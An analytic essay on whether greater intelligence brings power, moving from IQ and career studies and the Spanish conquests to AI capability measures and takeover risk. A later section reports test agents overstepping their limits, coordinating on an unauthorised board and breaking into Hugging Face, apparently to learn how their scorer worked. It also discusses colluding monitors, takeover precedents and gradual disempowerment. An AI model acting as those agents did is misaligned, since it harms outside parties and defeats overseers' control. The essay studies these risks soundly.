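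Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, wrote in a post that even among humans the smartest do not dominate, according to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*. In an interview quoted in Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, LeCun pointed to world politics, where "it’s not the smartest among us who are the chiefs". Perrigo answered that the people with an urge to dominate do end up in power.

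LeCun is almost certainly right that the most powerful person in a country is seldom the most intelligent. A country has one prime minister and millions of adults, so unless intelligence alone determined who got the job, someone more intelligent would nearly always be doing another one. But intelligence could still make a large difference to a person's chances of gaining power.

### What a test score measures

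Intelligence tests contain several kinds of problem. The one the Swedish military gave conscripts had four parts, covering reasoning, knowledge of synonyms, spatial ability (through a metal-folding task) and technical comprehension. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others. A review cited in Strenze's *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015) found this pattern across 460 data sets. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed it in 1904 to a general mental ability that people use on every task. Some sociologists think it reflects upbringing instead, because a child from a safe and stimulating home is better prepared for any test.

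An intelligence score ranks a person against other people. On the Swedish scale of 1 to 9, the average is 5 and each step is half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. IQ scores work the same way, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of usually 15 points. Someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98 percent of people, but isn't 30 percent more intelligent than average, because the scale has no true zero. The scale also doesn't measure the difference in intelligence between an average person and a chimpanzee.

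### Scores in youth and success later

Strenze's thesis includes his 2007 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. He used only studies that tested people's intelligence when they were young and recorded their education, occupation or income at least three years later, so a good career could hardly have caused a high score. He thought the best estimates came from studies that tested people before age 19 and measured their success after age 29.

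He reported the results as correlations. A correlation of 0 means knowing someone's score doesn't help to predict their income with a straight line, and a correlation of 1 means it predicts their income perfectly. Variance is the standard measure of how much people differ, and squaring the correlation gives the share of it that the prediction accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 percent, of the variance in income. Everything else, including luck, accounts for the other 91 percent.

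Squaring can make a useful predictor look trivial, so it helps to ask how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people comes out ahead. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the answer is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. A correlation of 0.3 gives 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Strenze's best estimates work out as follows:

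| Outcome | People | Correlation | Share of variance | Higher scorer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 26,504 | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| Occupation | 43,304 | 0.45 | 20% | 65% |
| Income | 29,152 | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |

These correlations are corrected for measurement error. The correction raised the one for income from 0.19. Strenze also found that an index combining parents' education, occupation and income predicted success nearly as well as intelligence did. *Young adult intelligence and education are correlated with socioeconomic status in midlife* (Mortensen, 2025), which covers 6,294 Danish men born in 1953, reports a smaller role for family background. Education and intelligence both predicted the men's status in middle age, while their parents' education and their fathers' class mattered less.

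Strenze also lists summaries of research on leadership, which is closer to power over other people than a good salary is. The correlation between intelligence and becoming the leader of a group was 0.25 across 65 studies, and groups with more intelligent leaders got more done. The correlation with success in negotiation was only 0.07, though that figure comes from five studies with 862 people in total. On these figures, intelligence helps people become leaders about as much as it helps them earn money.

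Grace uses such evidence to argue that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. She estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also notes that Mensa, a society for people with very high IQ scores, isn't a major force in the world, and she doubts that a more intelligent agent would gradually overtake one that started with more money and allies.

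Strenze's figures for different ages do not suggest that intelligence gives an income advantage that keeps compounding. The correlation between intelligence and income was close to zero for people in their early twenties, 0.27 in their early thirties and 0.31 in their late thirties, then fell to about 0.24 and stayed there. Some of the early growth is misleading, because the most intelligent people are often still students at 22 and earn very little.

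Part of the correlation may also come from institutions rewarding high test scores. Many American colleges admit students partly on tests that closely resemble IQ tests, and some employers have used such tests to hire. If this were the main reason high scorers succeed, we could learn little from the correlation about how intelligence helps people whom no college or employer has accepted. Strenze found very little direct research on the size of this effect. Family background can't explain the whole correlation, since intelligence still predicts success among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes.

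### Chief executives, politicians and top earners

Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, so economists can look up how the country's most powerful men scored at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked the scores of 1.3 million men to their later jobs. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5 percent.

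Half of these chief executives therefore came from the top 17 percent of men and half from the other 83 percent. A man in the top group was about five times as likely to run a large company as a man in the other group (0.5/0.17 divided by 0.5/0.83). This is a big effect, but most very intelligent men still don't come close to running a large company.

Military psychologists also interviewed each conscript and gave higher marks to those who were outgoing, persistent, calm and willing to take responsibility. These marks predicted who would become a chief executive better than the intelligence test did. Height was also a predictor. The median large-company chief was in the top 5 percent on intelligence, interview marks and height combined. But for every large-company chief, there were more than a hundred men in management who had a better combination than that median and did not run a large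 company during those seven years. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient.

Politicians show a similar pattern. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) used the same military tests to study Swedish local politicians and members of parliament. On average, the politicians scored clearly higher than the people they represented for both intelligence and leadership. They also scored higher than other people from similar families, so a privileged upbringing doesn't explain the difference. Intelligence therefore has some bearing on political power, although Grace points out that elected representatives are only slightly cleverer as a group and many voters outscore them.

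Among very high earners, the link with intelligence may disappear. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their pay. The pay figures covered ages 35 to 45, according to *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?* from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about 84 percent of men. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige among doctors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to their scores. The University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes the explanation that luck and social background probably matter a great deal at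 the top.

Finnish data don't show the same levelling off. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) used similar tests and the same age range, and found that average scores rose faster near the top of the earnings scale. He couldn't explain why the two countries differ. The plateau may therefore be due to something specific to Sweden, or to how the Swedish study measured pay, rather than to intelligence. But even in Finland, the average score among the top 1 percent of earners was at about the 80th percentile, so roughly one man in five scored above that average.

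### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

The people in the Swedish studies live under the same laws. Groups that meet as strangers share no such laws, and some have quickly gained control of others that were just as intelligent. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire and one of the largest cities in the world. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca empire, while an Inca army of tens of thousands was camped nearby.

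There is no good reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Within a few years, Inca rebels had learned to ride captured horses and fight with captured weapons. Historians give several reasons why the two sides differed in capability.

Disease caused much of the damage. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac, within three months of his taking power. Most Spaniards were immune because they had survived it as children. An epidemic may also have killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to a civil war that Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived. But smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, so it didn't weaken only one side.

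Most of Cortés's soldiers were local allies. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, first fought him and then joined him. In the final siege of Tenochtitlan, tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers fought beside fewer than a thousand Spaniards. Porters from Tlaxcala had carried the parts of thirteen small warships over the mountains so that the attackers could control the lake around the city.

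Steel swords, armour and horses gave each Spaniard a great advantage in open fighting, but their guns were few and slow to load. The Spaniards had also been conquering Caribbean islands for a quarter of a century, and seizing the local ruler was a tactic they knew well. Atahualpa had almost certainly never heard what had happened in Mexico.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argued from these events that a small force with few resources can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI might therefore not need an enormous lead to take over. To answer the objection that disease explains the conquests, he added the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, whose Portuguese fleet seized major ports around the Indian Ocean, where people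 had no special vulnerability to European diseases.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall rejects the story that a few exceptional men conquered empires. He argues that this story comes largely from the conquerors, who wrote to the king to claim rewards and so had reason to leave out their African and indigenous companions. He also thinks the conquest was much less complete than they claimed. An independent Inca state survived until 1572, and the last Maya kingdom until 1697.

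If Restall is right, Cortés's few hundred men joined one side in a war between Mexican states and came to lead that side. This weakens Kokotajlo's picture of a small force winning by itself, but not his broader point, because winning allies is one way of gaining capability. The Tlaxcalans helped win the war but still became subjects of the Spanish king. The Spaniards could keep what they had won partly because ships kept bringing more of them, and a small group without outside support could not count on such reinforcements.

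Kokotajlo's examples are also all successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with the same kinds of weapons and the same tradition of conquest, and only four survived. So the conquests show that such a takeover is possible, particularly against a divided opponent, but not that it is likely.

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a forum post, argues that social forces decide which individuals get power, but that communities with more "collective intelligence" and the opportunity to use it generally succeed at others' expense. The European conquests of the Americas fit this claim only if collective intelligence includes steel, horses and resistance to smallpox, which add to a group's capability but are not part of its intelligence.

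### Small differences and large ones

All this evidence refutes the idea that a slight edge in intelligence is enough to rule, but it is much weaker evidence about very large gaps. Suppose the boats in a harbour are all about 10 metres long, with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, and each extra metre adds 10 tonnes to a year's catch. Weather and luck add variation with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. The correlation between length and catch is then about 0.29, so length accounts for only 8 percent of the variance. Yet if the same rule holds for longer boats, a 30-metre trawler will catch 200 tonnes more than a 10-metre boat in an average year.

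The modest correlations between intelligence and power among people don't show how much power a far more intelligent agent would have. Such an agent could have an overwhelming advantage, or the benefits of intelligence could level off.

Grace uses chess to argue that human ability varies widely, answering the possible objection that people are too similar for intelligence to show its full effect. The best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Computers took about forty years to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

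That is a fair warning against assuming people are nearly identical at everything. But much of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from years of practice, so the gap doesn't measure how much their intelligence differs. People also vary much less in the abilities that seem to separate them from apes, such as learning a language and absorbing a culture.

Chess also shows that small and large gaps in skill can have very different effects. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 50-point rating lead should score about 57 percent of the available points, one with a 400-point lead about 91 percent, and one with a 2,000-point lead practically all of them. Resources matter most when the gap is small. A grandmaster who starts without a queen will lose to another grandmaster but can still beat a beginner. It is unknown whether a contest for control of a country would work like this, since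 it has no fixed rules and luck plays a larger part.

Institutions also limit how much power any individual can gain. A brilliant investor pays tax, a brilliant politician has one vote in parliament, and either can go to prison for breaking the law. Each has only one body and one working life, and needs the cooperation of thousands of people who can refuse. These limits lower the correlation between intelligence and power, and they would also constrain a more intelligent newcomer, as long as people could enforce them.

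## AI systems: what greater capability has let them do, and how far the comparison with species holds

The AI systems of 2023 and those of late 2026 differ far more in ability than two people who grew up in the same town. The newer systems complete longer and harder tasks, as expected if ability helps an agent reach its goals, although they are much less reliable in everyday work than in tests.

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 125.8 in Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on Epoch's September 2026 page about that model. According to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late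 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

A point on this index means little by itself. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that a five-point gain roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. At 14 points a year, that length would double about every four months.

### How METR measures the length of a task

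The task lengths come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and mostly uses their times as the lengths of the tasks. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

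P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a two-hour task and a one-in-three chance on a sixteen-hour task.

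Naam reads METR's chart for 80 percent success as showing that the horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours in early 2026, the latter for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

METR warns that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a time horizon is not how long a system can work unattended. It also cautions that the professionals start each task with as little context as a new hire, so a horizon of a given length does not represent that many hours of an experienced employee's work. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and agents do worse on messier work. Since May 2026 METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

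The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than advancing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has a unit that means the same amount at every level, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, so claims that progress is exponential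 or has stalled lack a proper scale.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact shape of the curve and any date extrapolated from it, but they do less to undermine the ranking of systems. A system that can do five-hour tasks can do more than one limited to half-hour tasks. The second-species argument depends on AI systems overtaking people, whatever the shape of the curve.

### Work that a computer can't mark

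METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

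The gap probably comes in part from how developers train the models. They reward successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can check success, as it often can in mathematics. thezvi reports in the newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A newsletter is weak evidence for a claim this large, but if the claim holds up, it would be hard to maintain that AI systems can only do short or easy things.

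Most research has no such check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

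The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed sensible directions, close to the ones the researchers had taken. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When other AI systems reviewed their drafts and found many of the same faults, the agents added caveats and carried on.

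Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Better models than these two are now available, so the result may not last.

Companies have begun to report how well AI agents do in ordinary work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers tasks that its own researchers give to agents. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI warned that some of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Success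 also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

Using the same kind of data, Naam calculates that agents can complete real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80 percent success. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than the lengths people infer from the capabilities index, and he concludes that the well-known charts are badly misleading.

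His figure and OpenAI's conflict less than they seem to. If we fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two October results, treating the tasks as three and six hours long, b is about 0.66, the 50 percent horizon is about 2.4 hours, and the 80 percent horizon is about 17 minutes. Two points give only a rough curve, but it shows how the same agents can seem able to do hours of work or only minutes of it, depending on how often we need them to succeed.

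How often AI systems need to succeed depends on the goal. A surgeon has to be right nearly every time, but a burglar who can try a hundred doors unnoticed needs only one to open. If each door has a 5 percent chance of opening, the burglar's chance of getting in somewhere is over 99 percent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

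METR published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. To METR, the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

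On that reading, Hugging Face's security was in the way of what the agents were pursuing, much as the ants were in the way of the suburb, and the agents had no hostility toward the company. A test score, or curiosity about how one works, was apparently enough to motivate them without a goal of gaining power over anyone.

The agents' motive is the least certain part of this account. METR inferred it from what the agents did and wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour. An agent that understands the scorer is also hard to distinguish from one that wants a high score, because knowing how a test is marked helps a great deal in passing it. It would be useful to know why the other 500 or so agents did not take part, since it would be much more reassuring if they saw the plan and refused than if they were busy with something else.

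OpenAI had set these agents to hack, so it is less surprising that they overstepped their limits than it would be if they had broken into a company during an ordinary task such as accounting. The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can now use their abilities to cause real effects outside the limits people set, but weaker evidence about how systems behave on more ordinary assignments. The agents were also far from having control over people, since they were running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could act against them once it knew.

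### Which checkpoints have moved

Richards and colleagues called the steps towards a fully automated economy "red flags" that would warn people if the danger was becoming more credible. People still carry out most of the physical steps, such as mining the metals, running the power stations and chip factories, laying the cables and building the data centres.

Richards and colleagues expected robotics to lag behind software, because software can be copied almost instantly and computers can do much of the work of improving it. The measurements by METR and OpenAI don't contradict this, since none of them covers physical work. Even a time horizon of a month wouldn't show that a model could carry out a physical repair.

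Their list did not include research, where the change is large. OpenAI announced in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. OpenAI's later figure of 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours suggests that a system that can do such tasks may not usually succeed at them.

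People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports whom OpenAI's staff credited for the ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, those who worked on the first stage of training attributed every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The staff who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

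The strongest outside evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Human researchers remained in control of the process.

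Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it would help competitors, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than leading. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace.

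Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and these estimates came from interviews and informal polls. But a twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a 1.9-fold gain for the company. If AI made 52 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/(0.48 + 0.52/12)). The unchanged work would then take up most of the remaining time, so further acceleration would depend on handing that work to AI too. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

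Checkpoints also depend on people noticing them and being willing to stop. The Hugging Face attack is discouraging on the first point, because it had been over for a week when OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits. The evidence on willingness is mixed. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, did not.

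### How far AI resembles a new species

As Carlsmith pointed out, people shape AI in a way that apes never shaped humans. Engineers choose what a system learns from, reward the behaviour they like and decide which version to release. In that respect AI is more like a breed of dog than a rival species. Breeding has a fairly good record. It has produced dogs that herd sheep and guide blind people, and no breed has taken control from humans. But breeders select for what they can see, and selecting for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. AI developers likewise can reward only what they can measure, and if METR is right about Hugging Face, hundreds of agents put great effort into finding out how the measuring worked.

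Unlike breeders, developers can also run the same model through thousands of tests before anyone uses it, and withdraw it if they dislike the results. Apes never had this option with humans. This is the largest difference in our favour, and the main reason not to infer our future directly from what happened to gorillas.

But programs can be copied faster than animals can breed. The best-protected gorilla groups in the Virungas grew by 4.1 percent a year. At OpenAI, the work agents did for each researcher grew elevenfold between May and October 2026, to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day. People may be able to control an invading species during the time it needs to breed, whereas a program needs only computers to multiply, though it can't make those by itself.

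Copies of a model share its faults as well as its strengths, which could make them less effective at monitoring each other. Suppose each of three systems detects 70 percent of another system's attempts to break the rules. If the three fail independently, they will all miss an attempt only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Three copies of one model might all miss the same 30 percent, so the second and third would add nothing. Copies might also side with the system they are monitoring. The agents at Hugging Face were all OpenAI's, and many of them helped each other.

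Systems from different companies might be better at checking one another, because their makers train them separately and have reason to expose a rival's failures. A newly arrived species wouldn't necessarily be divided in this way, so the comparison may be too gloomy here as well. But developers use similar methods and train on much of the same human text, so their systems may share blind spots. Rivalry between powerful groups also doesn't reliably help weaker ones. The Tlaxcalans, for example, sided with Cortés against the Aztecs and still came under Spanish rule.

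A language model has learned a good deal from human writing about local laws and where people keep their money, while an animal arriving on a new continent knows nothing about either. This knowledge makes the model easier to trade and negotiate with than any animal, but it also makes it easier for the model to deceive us.

### Losing control without an attack

The usual account of an AI takeover adds lethal goals to I. J. Good's self-improving machine. In late 2025 sceptics could reply that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, a system with its own strategic awareness, or misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to correct. They described AI models as narrow statistical products. They also thought that a financial bubble had inflated the talk of extinction, and that this talk distracted people from the power of a few technology companies.

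Events in 2026 have made part of this reply out of date. "Narrow" is a poor description of systems that complete almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks OpenAI's staff give them. AI now seems to be speeding up its own development, though people still direct the work. At Hugging Face, agents worked together toward an aim that nobody had given them. The rest of the reply still stands. No AI system designs its own successor unaided, and the misalignment seen so far has killed no one and has been correctable. A bubble wouldn't settle the matter either way, because investors can overpay for a technology that works. Many internet companies went bankrupt after 2000, but the internet kept growing.

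Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without a sudden leap in AI ability or a plot by the machines. They say economies, governments and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. People also steer these systems without trying, because the systems can't function without human work. For over a century, about 60 percent of US national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy. Companies sell coffee, for example, because people want it and have wages to buy it.

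If AI systems do people's work more cheaply, people stop being paid for it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, so each company has a reason to hand a few more decisions to AI. Governments funded by taxes from AI companies depend less on their citizens. Change in one area also makes change in the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion.

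An invented example shows how this could look like success. People at first receive all of an economy's income of 100. Years later the total has grown to 1,000, but AI-run businesses control 800 of it and people get 200. People have twice the income they had before but direct only a fifth of the spending, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If the businesses then bid up land and energy to more than twice their old price, people can afford less of both than they could at the start. Relative disempowerment could become absolute in this way, with people struggling to meet basic needs in an economy that seems rich.

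The argument depends on how completely AI replaces human labour. Earlier machines took over weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs, which is why labour's share of income stayed steady. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines did narrow tasks, while AI may come to do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. Current figures don't settle whether it will. An agent that fails on more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks still needs a person working with it, and AI is further from taking over physical work.

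It also depends on what happens to ownership. If people hold the shares, the 800 belongs to them, whoever makes the daily decisions. Shareholders already know little about how their companies run, and they still get their dividends because courts enforce their rights. But the argument is that people's control over the courts and the government would weaken at the same time. Oil states offer some evidence about governments that don't need to tax their citizens' work. Several are autocracies. Norway has remained a democracy, but it was one before it found oil. This suggests strong institutions can outlast the need for human labour, at least for some decades and while people still staff them.

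Polls of OpenAI's researchers give a small example of how dependence on AI grows. When the company asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. In another poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, as Infobae reports. These are hypothetical choices by people who build AI, so they are weak evidence of what nurses or builders would choose. But the researchers would willingly give up colleagues for a tool that works better, and a company full of people who feel this way will find it hard to switch the tool off.

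By the end of 2026 writers on AI were openly debating whether people should hand control to it at all. thezvi, in *AI #197*, reports that many reject the idea, but also that many expect strong pressure towards it once superintelligence exists. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this pressure could build up even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, because the owners compete with each other. The comparison with gorillas is close in this respect. People took the gorillas' forests without a joint decision and without the gorillas having any say, as farmers cleared one field at a time for ordinary reasons.
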